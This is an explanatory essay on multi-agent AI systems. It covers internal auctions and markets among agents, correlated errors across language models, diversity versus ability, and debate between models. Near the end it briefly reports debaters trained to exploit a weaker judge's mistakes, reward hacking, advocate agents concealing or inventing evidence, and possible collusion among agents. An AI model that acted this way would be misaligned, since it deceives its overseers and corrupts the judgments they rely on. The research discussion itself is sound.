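In the *News Market* test, the system answered questions about invented corporate scandals. The evidence was spread across four document collections, and two agents with different search instructions competed to search each one. A sales agent then wrote the answer. In the test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, ten agents each held one paragraph and three others competed to answer.

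| System | News Market accuracy | Cost per task | HotpotQA accuracy | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents | 73.4% | 0.102¢ | 85.0% | 0.344¢ |
| One Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent | 48.4% | 0.035¢ | 84.8% | 0.042¢ |
| One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 78.8% | 1.060¢ | 91.2% | 1.677¢ |

On the News Market, the small model improved by 25 percentage points at about three times the cost, which was still a tenth of the larger model's cost. On HotpotQA, the market only matched the single small agent and cost eight times as much. The market's accuracy was measured on the last 100 tasks of training, not on a separate test set.

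A central *assessor* accounted for much of the cost and probably for much of the success. The assessor is a language model that reads the evidence gathered so far and rates each agent from 0 to 10 on how useful it would be next. The bidding networks receive only these ratings. In the News Market, the assessor is instructed to give the sales agent 0 or 1 until all the necessary facts have been gathered, and to give high ratings to agents that hold missing facts.

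An orchestrator choosing the next agent would make much the same judgment. The comparison doesn't show how much the auction added, because it was with single agents rather than with an orchestrator that simply ran the highest-rated agent. The assessor accounted for nearly half the market's cost on the News Market and about 94% on HotpotQA.

A third test, on olympiad mathematics, did include an orchestrator. Agents bid to propose a solution, check it or refine it, while another agent bid to submit the current answer. Work on a problem stopped when the submitter outbid everyone else. The auction therefore determined how much compute each problem got by comparing the expected value of more work with the value of stopping.

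| System | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Two refinements every time | 71.8% | 2 |
| Orchestrator | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The reported standard errors imply about 1,000 test problems, and the auction's lead over the orchestrator was statistically significant. But the orchestrator only followed a prompt, while the auction's value estimates came from training on similar problems. Training the orchestrator might have closed the gap, which was about two points. Counting refinements also leaves out the resources the assessor used.

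### How much competition is enough

A first-price auction can choose the wrong agent even when several bid. Suppose one tester values the code at 10 and bids 6, while another values it at 8 and bids 7. The second tester wins, and the total value is 8 instead of 10. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies how large this loss can be.

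In equilibrium, a first-price auction always achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best allocation, or about 63%. If at least two bidders always value the job at no less than a fraction α of the average highest value, the guarantee rises to

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α at one half, this is about 82%. The formula holds because competition between the two bidders keeps the winning bid, and so the value achieved, at or above the fraction α, and the general guarantee of 63% still applies to the rest.

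Two bidders may not be enough when competition is usually, but not always, present. If a given number of bidders all reach 90% of the average highest value nine times out of ten, the guarantee stays at about 63% when that number is two, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen. These are worst cases for a single auction, and losses in the researchers' simulations were often much smaller. The guarantees don't cover a chain of auctions, where one low price reduces what earlier agents can afford to bid.

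Trivedi and colleagues also suggest that the organiser enter a model of its own. In the invoicing company, a cheap in-house tester that could bid up to 6 would prevent the specialist from buying the code for 0.1. The company would have to maintain a second tester that rarely works, but this may cost little if it only has to bid.

### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) uses a market to improve a population of agents. The agents all use the same language model and differ only in their prompts, bids and balances. Each prompt contains a wake-up condition, which determines whether the agent competes at a given step, and instructions for what to do if it wins. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade, and the last agent to act collects the reward.

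The system, not the agent, sets each agent's bid. When a newcomer first wakes up, its bid is set slightly above the highest competing bid and never changes. This guarantees that the system tries every newcomer whose wake-up condition is ever met. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents that estimate how well suited they are to a task and bid accordingly, but in the published system only the decision to wake up depends on the task.

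Even when each agent's bid is fixed, prices can approach the right level as new agents outbid existing ones. Suppose a coder bids 5 for designs and sells its code for 8. A new coder that bids 5.1 takes over the work, then another enters at 5.2, and so on. A coder that entered at 8.2 would lose 0.2 on every job and eventually go broke. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up just below the value of the best available agent. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring with stable payoffs, and that nearly ideal newcomers always have a chance of appearing.

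Agents also pay a regular *rent*, so an agent that never wins eventually runs out of credits. The system removes bankrupt agents and replaces them in two ways. *Exploitation* copies a rich agent with a small change to its prompt (a mutation). *Exploration* rewrites a failed agent's prompt to correct its mistakes or try something different. New agents start with some credits, which gives them time to become useful. If a newcomer starts with 10 credits and pays a rent of 1 per task, it has about ten tasks to earn something. An agent that is slow to become useful could still go bankrupt first, just as successive halving can eliminate slow starters.

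The researchers also tried bids written by the language model, one constant bid for everyone, and bids proportional to wealth, but fixed newcomer bids worked best. The researchers note that Baum had seen speculative bubbles when agents could adjust their bids. But a fixed bid can't reflect a particular task. A coder whose work is worth 9 on simple features and 2 on difficult ones bids the same for both, unless its wake-up condition distinguishes them. During testing, the system also switches off payments and population changes, which leaves a fixed order of priority among the agents that wake up.

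### How strong the results are

Qi and colleagues tested the system in five domains.

| Domain | Test set | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | Size not stated | 57.0% best run, 43.9% mean | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial research | 20 tasks | 60.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| Scientific research | 20 tasks | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best run | 1.8% mean, 5.0% best run, self-improving agents |
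| Chip design (lower is better) | 24 calculations | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent |
| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | One problem | 673, average of three attempts | 930, evolutionary coding agent |

The headline result on MATH, a set of competition problems, is a rise from 15.9% to 57.0% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but the 57.0% comes from a best run. The mean in the ablation table is 43.9%, 8 percentage points below the single-agent baseline of 51.9%. That baseline is the model's officially reported score; the researchers did not measure it themselves under the same conditions. The market greatly improved agents that could write only short outputs, but on average they still did worse than one unrestricted agent.

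The financial and scientific results come from very few tasks. In finance, scores of 60% and 45% on 20 tasks mean 12 correct answers against 9. In science, the best run got four tasks right, compared with one for the competing system's best run. A single score near 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even the 15-point lead in finance could be due to chance.

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see how much it mattered. On the financial tasks, the auction mattered least.

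| Financial research | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% |
| Single agent | 45.0% |

Removing exploration lowered performance by 26.5 points, while removing the auction lowered it by 4.5, a difference of less than one task. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting the prompts of failed agents and copying successful ones, much as in the evolutionary searches for better programs. Credits may still help by showing which agents to copy and which to replace, but a central score could also do that.

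The scientific experiment supports this reading. Descendants of a single agent were responsible for success in nine of the eleven successful training tasks. Over several mutations, that agent's instructions grew from four general points to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns before solving them.

In chip design, the agents searched for ways to run calculations using less energy and time. An older method without language models scored 80.2, so the single language-model agent achieved about nine tenths of the market's improvement over it. The data-transfer result is the strongest sign that having many agents isn't enough, since repeated attempts by a group without market selection reached only 999. But that group also lacked prompt evolution, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped.

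The team also hasn't shown that a market is the best use of a given amount of compute. According to John, it still plans to compare its agent societies with a stronger model and with a single model that gets more compute per problem, all on equal budgets. The societies had 10 to 17 agents, and at every step a model has to judge whether each one should wake up, while an orchestrator could read the situation once and choose which agent to wake.

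### Hayek's argument inside one organisation

Qi and colleagues take their inspiration from Hayek's argument against central economic planning. In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board could run an economy efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could have the necessary information. His argument for markets has three premises: knowledge is dispersed among many people, those people can act on what they know, and prices give them the information they need about everyone else.

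#### Knowledge is dispersed

Hayek was thinking of facts such as which lorry is half empty today or which customer can wait. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date before it reaches a planner. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI makes this less true by turning more local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy and process. Firms were moving in this direction long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to give away samples.

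The premise is weaker still for AI agents in one organisation. If they share a model, they share everything it learned in training. Most of what one agent knows and another doesn't is in its context, which is already text. The orchestrator can read Growth's campaign data or ask a copy of Growth's model to study it, whereas a human employer can't copy what is in an employee's head.

But reading takes compute, and access doesn't guarantee understanding. Even models that read complete logs often fail to find the step that caused a failure. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include this limit in a model of a firm with N local units, of which headquarters can process only K. Central control is more valuable if

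λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

Here λ is the factor by which central coordination raises the value of a manager's investment, and α is the share of that value the manager could achieve without headquarters. With three units and α at one half, central control is better if λ exceeds 2 when headquarters can process all three units, or 6 when it can process only one. Central control can also be better at lower values of λ.

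In the model, decentralisation helps because managers who own their assets invest more effort in them. Sub-agents own nothing, and the company can train them to work hard without giving them ownership. The model may therefore understate the case for central control in an organisation of AI agents.

#### Agents can act on what they know

An AI agent in a market needs to know when its work is worth buying. Fradkin and Krishnan note that market mechanisms work when agents can price their own costs and constraints accurately, which the models they tested could not do. The successful systems work around this limitation. DeepMind's agents rely on trained networks and a central assessor, and the agents in *Economy of Minds* don't calculate bids at all.

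Local decisions can still be better when time is short or a situation is new. A controller on Earth can't steer a Mars rover around a rock, because a signal takes several minutes to get there. An office agent can reach its orchestrator in seconds, although the orchestrator can become a bottleneck if thousands of agents wait for its answers. But an agent can act on local knowledge without a market. The orchestrator could give Quality a fixed budget and let it choose which bugs to fix.

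#### Prices convey what agents need to know

DeepMind's translation experiment gives the clearest support for this premise. The Spanish-to-English translator learned to bid about $0.88 for a document whose true value, based on later prices and the translator's own costs, was about $0.85. It learned this from what the next buyers paid, without seeing the whole network.

Prices stopped conveying this information once a buyer had no rivals. The tester could offer 0.1 whatever the quality of the code, because no other agent was bidding against it. Internal prices also depend on the final reward. If the company pays 10 for any feature that passes its tests, agents will pay for designs that help code pass, even if customers don't want the feature.

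Prices are especially useful when people can't or won't share the information behind them, but agents in one company can send the information itself. The coder can tell the designer that its last plan had no error handling, which is more useful than a drop in price from 5 to 3. When a number is enough, the orchestrator can calculate one without any trading, such as the shadow price that ZEBRA uses to divide a token budget. The orchestrator then resembles Lange and Lerner's planning board.

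### Choosing between a planner and a market

Some economists and philosophers think that better computers can't make economic planning work. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that without a market there would be no entrepreneurs, whose initiative drives the allocation of resources, and that AI can't recreate them. This argument is about whole economies, whereas a company that plans its internal budgets still buys and sells in an outside market, and can close or be replaced if its plans are bad. But the argument does suggest a weakness in paying agents only for jobs somebody has already requested, because no agent would earn credits by noticing an opportunity nobody else had thought of.

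Growth, Quality and Cost are poor candidates for an internal market. Each is the only agent in its role, and they don't hand a job from one to the next. The company can read their logs, and an equal split of compute lost only 4% in the earlier example, so the orchestrator can allocate compute reasonably well using rough estimates.

A market makes more sense for writing features if the company has many designers, coders and testers working on thousands of similar jobs. It would be even more useful if outside suppliers ran those agents and hid their logs and costs. The company could then no longer solve the problem by reading everything, because the knowledge would be dispersed in the way Hayek described. It would also need enough rival suppliers at every step, because a single buyer can ruin the whole chain. And it would have to watch for collusion among the suppliers.

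## Different strategies without different goals

An internal market works only if several agents compete for each job, but the company has little to choose from if they all do the same thing. Ten design agents that run on one model and read the same request may submit ten versions of one design. The owner can often get more varied designs without scoring the agents on different metrics, which would change what they aim for.

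### Four kinds of diversity

Suppose the invoicing company runs two Growth agents. If they differ in *approach* (strategy diversity), one might write adverts while the other contacts accountants who could recommend the program. If they differ in *underlying model*, one might run on Claude and the other on Gemini. If they differ in *information*, one might have read customers' complaints and the other the sales records. If they differ in *metric* (metric diversity), the company might score one on new users and the other on revenue.

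Agents can differ in approach, objective, model or information without differing in the others. Two copies of one model, with the same data and the same metric, will work differently if their prompts name different approaches. Two agents with different metrics may both offer a free month. Different models or information can lead to different approaches but don't guarantee them. The market in MarketBench probably benefited from its mix of models, and Pang's code reviewers probably benefited from having different information.

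### When a second approach pays

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of tasks, so at least one succeeds on 84%. If they always fail together, that figure stays at 60%. In general, at least one succeeds on (84 − 24ρ)% of tasks, where ρ is the correlation between their failures, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 72%.

The value of a second agent therefore depends on its success rate on the tasks the first one fails. A near copy of the first agent might succeed on a tenth of those tasks, which raises the total from 60% to 64%. An independent agent that succeeds on only 30% of all tasks raises it to 72%. An orchestrator that ranked agents by their own success rates would pick the near copy.

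The earlier example of Quality's repeated attempts at one bug also assumed that the attempts were independent. If they all start from the same wrong guess about the cause, the later ones add nothing.

The company also has to recognise which attempt worked. Tests can show this for software, but many tasks have no such test. If the company picks an answer at random whenever the two independent agents disagree, it is right 60% of the time overall, the same as with one agent. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of three independent agents is right about 65% of the time, although at least one of them is right 94% of the time.

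### How often language models fail together

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten choices per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

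Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. An orchestrator that buys the two best models from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

These figures show what models answer when both fail, but the 84% in the example depends on how often both fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that reflects both how often two models fail together and whether they give the same answer. It divides the number of cases in which both give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. For the two agents that each succeed 60% of the time, the measure can't exceed 25% if they fail independently, and it reaches 100% if they always fail together with the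 same answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would have left only about 0.3% of applicants without an interview, but around 20% got none. Some of this difference is legitimate, because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A law firm might therefore gain up to 8 percentage points over the best model if it could check each answer against the statute, but it would lose 6 if it only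 counted votes.

Using another model to do the checking only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes. If Growth and Quality run on the same model, Quality may approve errors it would have made itself.

Models' ideas overlap, as their errors do. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that code written by a model varies less than the code the model was trained on. Changing the prompt or the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did not solve this.

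### Hong and Page's theorem

An orchestrator that needs ten agents could take the top ten from a ranking or pick ten at random. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, gave conditions under which the random group does better. In their model, each possible solution to a problem has a value. An agent starts from some solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck, and the next agent continues from there. The group stops only when every member is stuck. The theorem has four premises:

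- An agent never moves to a worse solution, and restarting it where it stopped changes nothing.
- No agent reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one agent in the population can improve on it.
- One agent has a higher average result than all the others.

The theorem compares a group drawn at random from the population with a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a much larger number of draws. The same agent can be drawn many times. Hong and Page prove that, for suitable numbers of draws, the random group does better.

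In the proof, a large enough random group contains every agent in the population, so by the third premise it never gets stuck before reaching the best solution. If the other set of draws is large enough, its top performers are all copies of the single best agent. By the second premise, that agent sometimes fails to reach the best solution, and its copies get stuck at the same points.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which agents searched a circle of 2,000 points with random values between 0 and 100. Each agent had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. When steps could be up to 12 points long, the ten best agents averaged 92.56 working together, while ten randomly chosen agents working together averaged 94.53. The best agents shared many of the same step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. The random agents were also only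 slightly worse individually. In one typical run, they averaged 85.6 when working alone, compared with 87.1 for the ten best.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions can have the same value, so one agent may move from the first to the second and another may move back, and the group never improves. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. But the premises then already imply that the whole population together always succeeds and that copies of the best agent sometimes fail, so the conclusion adds very little.

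Thompson illustrates this by choosing among six agents by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six agents. In 10,000 throws, the best agent will come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of it. No employer can hire fifty people from six applicants, so Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring.

A company can do this with AI agents, and it might well fill a team with copies of the top-ranked model. The theorem therefore fits such a company better than it fits an ordinary employer. However, copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, whereas the copies in the theorem always behave identically.

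Thompson also objects to the simulation. It doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises, because agents that can look only 20 points ahead will usually all get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle. Thompson also built groups with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and found that they did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness.

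Kuehn's reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but grants that the point about randomness is valuable. Grim, Singer and colleagues tested that point in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Hong and Page's measure treats the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both agents try the same three steps. Grim and colleagues built groups that covered as many different steps as possible, and these clearly beat random groups. The benefit therefore seems to come from covering more approaches, which random selection achieves only roughly.

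Grim and colleagues also repeated the original simulation on 1,000 random circles, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. But they doubt that the "best" agents have any real skill, because doing well on one random circle doesn't predict doing well on another. They then made the problem smoother, so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Skill now carried over from one problem to the next, and beyond a certain smoothness the group of top performers narrowly won (for example, 0.760 against 0.756). When agents could choose from a wider range of steps, the random group won again.

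An orchestrator can't use simulations like these to work out how much ability to give up for variety. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, agrees that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases, but defends the "baton-passing" mechanism behind it, in which one member takes over where another gets stuck.

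Kim and colleagues found that highly accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, which supports a different part of the argument. An orchestrator can use both ideas without the theorem by recording where its best agent gets stuck, then looking for an agent that makes progress from there.

### Rivalry for credit

Even if several approaches are available, every agent may choose the most promising one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) begins with the theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. Almost every chemist in Europe favoured it in the 1770s, but the field had abandoned it by 1804. If every chemist had worked only on the theory that looked best at the time, nobody would have developed its rival. Kitcher argues that scientists who compete for credit can spread themselves over theories better than scientists who each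 work on the theory the evidence favours.

Suppose ten agents can use method A, which has a 60% chance of working, or method B, which has a 40% chance. The methods succeed or fail independently, and putting extra agents on one doesn't raise its chance of working. If all ten agents choose A because it is more likely to work, the group succeeds 60% of the time.

Now suppose the company offers a prize of 1 for each method that works, shared equally by the agents that used it. With six agents on A and four on B, each agent expects 0.6/6 = 0.4/4 = 0.1. An agent that moved from A to B would expect 0.4/5 = 0.08, and one that moved from B to A would expect about 0.086, so no agent gains by moving. At least one method now works 76% of the time. All ten agents have the same kind of objective, so they don't need different metrics to choose different strategies.

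Science has a harsher rule, which gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), explains this *priority rule* as a way to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits most. If the company applied the rule to its ten agents by offering only one prize, and each method were equally likely to finish first when both work, a split of six and four would still be stable.

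Shared prizes can fail to draw any agents to a method that is unlikely to work. If B has only a 5% chance, an agent on A with nine others expects 0.06 and would expect 0.05 on B, so all ten stay on A. Moving one agent to B would leave A's chance unchanged and raise the group's chance from 60% to 62%. An agent scored on the team's result would move if it knew that everyone else was on A. But if all ten reasoned this way at the same time, they would all move to B.

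The example also assumes that agents know both chances and can see how many others are using each method. Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that slightly weakening two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models leads to qualitatively different behaviour. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) found in simulations that mixed groups do well in many areas of research, because "mavericks" who explore new ground stimulate "followers" to produce more. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. A company that rewarded its agents only for being first would have the same problem, because agents would get no reward for checking a result.

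An orchestrator that knows both methods can assign one agent to each, get the same 76% without rivalry, and give the other eight agents different work. Shared prizes are more useful when the orchestrator doesn't know the methods, or when outside suppliers run the agents and choose the methods themselves.

### Keeping strategies apart

The most direct way to get different strategies is to assign them. An orchestrator can tell one Growth agent to work on adverts, another on accountants and a third on former customers, then score all three on new paying customers. This takes three lines of text, but somebody has to think of the strategies.

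Separate populations, like the islands in AdaEvolve, don't need a list of directions. Each population develops its own line of work, so an early success in one can't replace everything in the others. But populations that start from the same model may still arrive at the same idea.

*Quality-diversity search* keeps an archive of the best solution of each kind. In a well-known version called MAP-Elites, the designer divides solutions into cells by their features. A new solution competes only with the current solution in its cell, and the system creates new variants from solutions anywhere in the archive.

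Growth could sort its campaigns into twelve cells, one for each combination of three channels and four types of customer. Suppose an email to dentists brings in three customers and an advert for builders brings in nine. A knockout would drop the email, but the archive keeps it if no other email to dentists has done better. Growth might later discover that the email's opening line also works on builders. The archive still scores every campaign on the same metric, and channel and customer type only determine which campaigns compete with each other.

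But variety uses up budget. If Growth has 12 units of compute a week and spreads them evenly over 12 cells, each kind of campaign gets one unit, which may be too little for any to work. The designer also has to choose features that matter, because an archive sorted by the colour of the advert would fill up with the same idea in different colours.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic point out another weakness of evolutionary methods that judge ideas only by their scores. If an idea fails because of a bad setting, the search may abandon the whole direction. A language model can read the log, correct the setting and try again. *Economy of Minds* does something similar when it rewrites failed agents' prompts.

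### Research agents with and without assigned directions

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of agents, one with assigned directions and one without. Both teams worked on the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers.

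Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own direction, reached 0.97 in five days. This took 800 hours of agents' time and cost about $18,000. Each agent worked separately but could read the others' findings and download their code.

A second team of nine, which had no assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Both teams used the same model and metric, so the difference cannot be due to the model or the metric.

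To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models. They calculated the *entropy* of the agents' choices at each point in the run, which shows how evenly the agents were spread over the families. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, about 1 bit if five work in one and four in another, and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different family. Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Assigning directions prevented this, even though the agents could read one another's findings.

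The experiment is good evidence that giving agents different directions keeps their ideas different, but weaker evidence that this variety caused the higher score. The researchers ran only one team of each kind, on one dataset. The directions may also have helped because they contained good suggestions. Giving all nine agents the same promising direction would have helped separate these explanations.

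How specific the directions are also seems to matter. In preliminary tests, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. The pool itself was full of self-training ideas, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. With looser directions, agents could run a quick test and change their plans.

*FML-bench* (2025) also supports the link between variety and results. It compared programs that use language models to do machine-learning research. When the programs ran on the same model, those that explored more varied ideas tended to do better. TheAIScientist and AIDE, for example, explored more widely than Claude Code and performed better overall. But these programs also differ in other ways that could affect their results. When the same program ran on different models, variety was no longer decisive, because the models also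 differed in how well they reasoned and wrote code.

Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of the stranger ideas was to select training examples partly by checking whether similar examples had the same label, and it scored 0.75. An orchestrator that gives resources only to directions it expects to succeed would never find such ideas, so it should reserve part of its budget for the others.

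## When different metrics improve the whole

A company can get varied strategies by assigning them, as Wen and colleagues did with nine agents that all had the same metric, so the need for variety doesn't by itself justify different metrics. The claim for different metrics is that, for some tasks, agents scored on them serve the organisation's goal better than the same agents would if they were all scored on that goal and had the same compute.

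Three main arguments support the claim that giving agents different metrics improves the whole. Opposed agents may collect more evidence, specialised opponents may make an agent more robust, and a narrow metric may be easier to learn from than a distant goal. Few experiments change only the metrics, so most of the evidence supports only part of the claim.

### Two advocates or one investigator

Suppose the invoicing company has to decide whether to cut its price, raise it or leave it alone. If the orchestrator has evidence for a change in only one direction, it should make that change. If it has evidence for both directions or neither, it should leave the price alone.

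*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) studies who should look for the evidence in decisions like this. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that the model assumes outsiders can verify a decision more easily than the information behind it. The investigator's reward can therefore depend only on the decision.

Say that searching for evidence on one side costs an agent 1 and succeeds 40% of the time. The company rewards a single investigator only when the price changes, because an agent also rewarded for no change could collect the reward without searching. Searching one side gives the agent a 40% chance of the reward, and searching both raises it to 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, because evidence for a cut and evidence for a rise cancel out if the agent finds both. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward has to be at least 12.5 to make it worthwhile.

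Now suppose the company uses two agents, and rewards one only if the price falls and the other only if it rises. An agent wins when it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 24% of the time for each agent if both search. An agent that doesn't search never wins, so a reward of about 4.2 is enough to make each agent search.

| Arrangement | Chance of reward | Smallest reward that works | Average total paid |
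|---|---|---|---|
| One investigator | 48% | 12.5 | 6 |
| Two advocates | 24% each | 4.2 | 2 |

If each search succeeded 60% of the time, a second search would lower the single investigator's chance of a reward from 60% to 48%, so no reward for changing the price, however large, would make it search both sides. The two advocates would still search. The table's 40% example also assumes that the investigator commits to both searches in advance. An investigator that sees the first result before starting the second search will stop if it has found something, because more evidence can only cancel what it has.

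The saving from 6 to 2 matters little if the reward is a training score rather than money. More importantly, the score may not have to depend on the decision. If the company can later tell whether the new price was right, it can score a single investigator on that, which gives the investigator a reason to search both sides. The argument for advocates is therefore strongest when the true result arrives too late, or depends on too many other things, to serve as a score. Advocates may keep their advantage even if the company reads the agents' logs. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also depend on the information an agent supplies, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

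### Advocates that stop early or hide evidence

An advocate's incentive to look for evidence can weaken once its opponent has found some. Suppose the agent arguing for a price cut finds good evidence first. The other agent can then at best keep the price unchanged, which earns it nothing, so it stops looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the company then has to reward both agents for an unchanged price too, which means an idle agent sometimes gets a reward.

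They suggest letting the agents search in turn. If the first agent finds evidence for a cut, the company rewards the second for keeping the price unchanged. If the first finds nothing, the company rewards the second for getting the price raised. In the example, a reward of 2.5 is enough for the second agent in either case. But searching in turn makes the decision take longer, or leaves each agent less time to search. Most European governments prepare budgets in turn, with the spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

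An advocate may also find evidence and keep quiet about it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), cited by Beniers and colleagues, assume that agents can conceal information but not falsify it. A decision-maker that understands the agents' motives draws conclusions from their silence, but an unsophisticated one learns only what it is told. It is more likely to learn a fact if agents with opposed interests both have access to it. For example, if a price cut worked in Spain and failed in France, an agent that favours price cuts will report the result from Spain, and an agent that opposes them will report the result from France.

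Some facts remain hidden even with opposed advocates. For example, if the billing software can't handle any change of price, neither advocate gains by reporting that. Language models can also invent evidence, which these economic models rule out, so the orchestrator should accept only claims that it can check against a record. Opposed agents can also do too much research. *Extremists into Truth-tellers* models a firm and a consumer group that compete to influence a government, and finds that they spend too much on producing information.

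### Debates between language models

AI safety researchers have tested a similar arrangement called *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. They usually compare it with a single advocate that argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate, with questions about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic.

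Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single advocate left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The final scores are less impressive than the rise, because guessing would give 50%. The 9-point difference between them could also be chance, since the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 judges.

An orchestrator is usually a model, and debate had mixed results when the judges were models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports more favourable results, with debate beating a single advocate for all five types of judge it compared.

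Differences in information may explain some of this disagreement. According to Carro and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, but it doesn't consistently beat a judge who answers alone when everyone has the same information.

Most of these debaters only followed a prompt, so the experiments don't show what opposed scores do in training. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that do. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge, which raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less *reward hacking* than standard training on another model's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Kenton and colleagues' result is closer to a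 test of the claim because it compares two ways of scoring.

### Debate and equal compute

A debate uses several times as many tokens as a single answer, and a model could instead use those tokens to answer the question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. Of 123 results in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, 53 showed no advantage over repeated answers from one agent. On average, the multi-agent systems were about 4 percentage points less accurate than single agents that could take repeated samples or had a matched budget.

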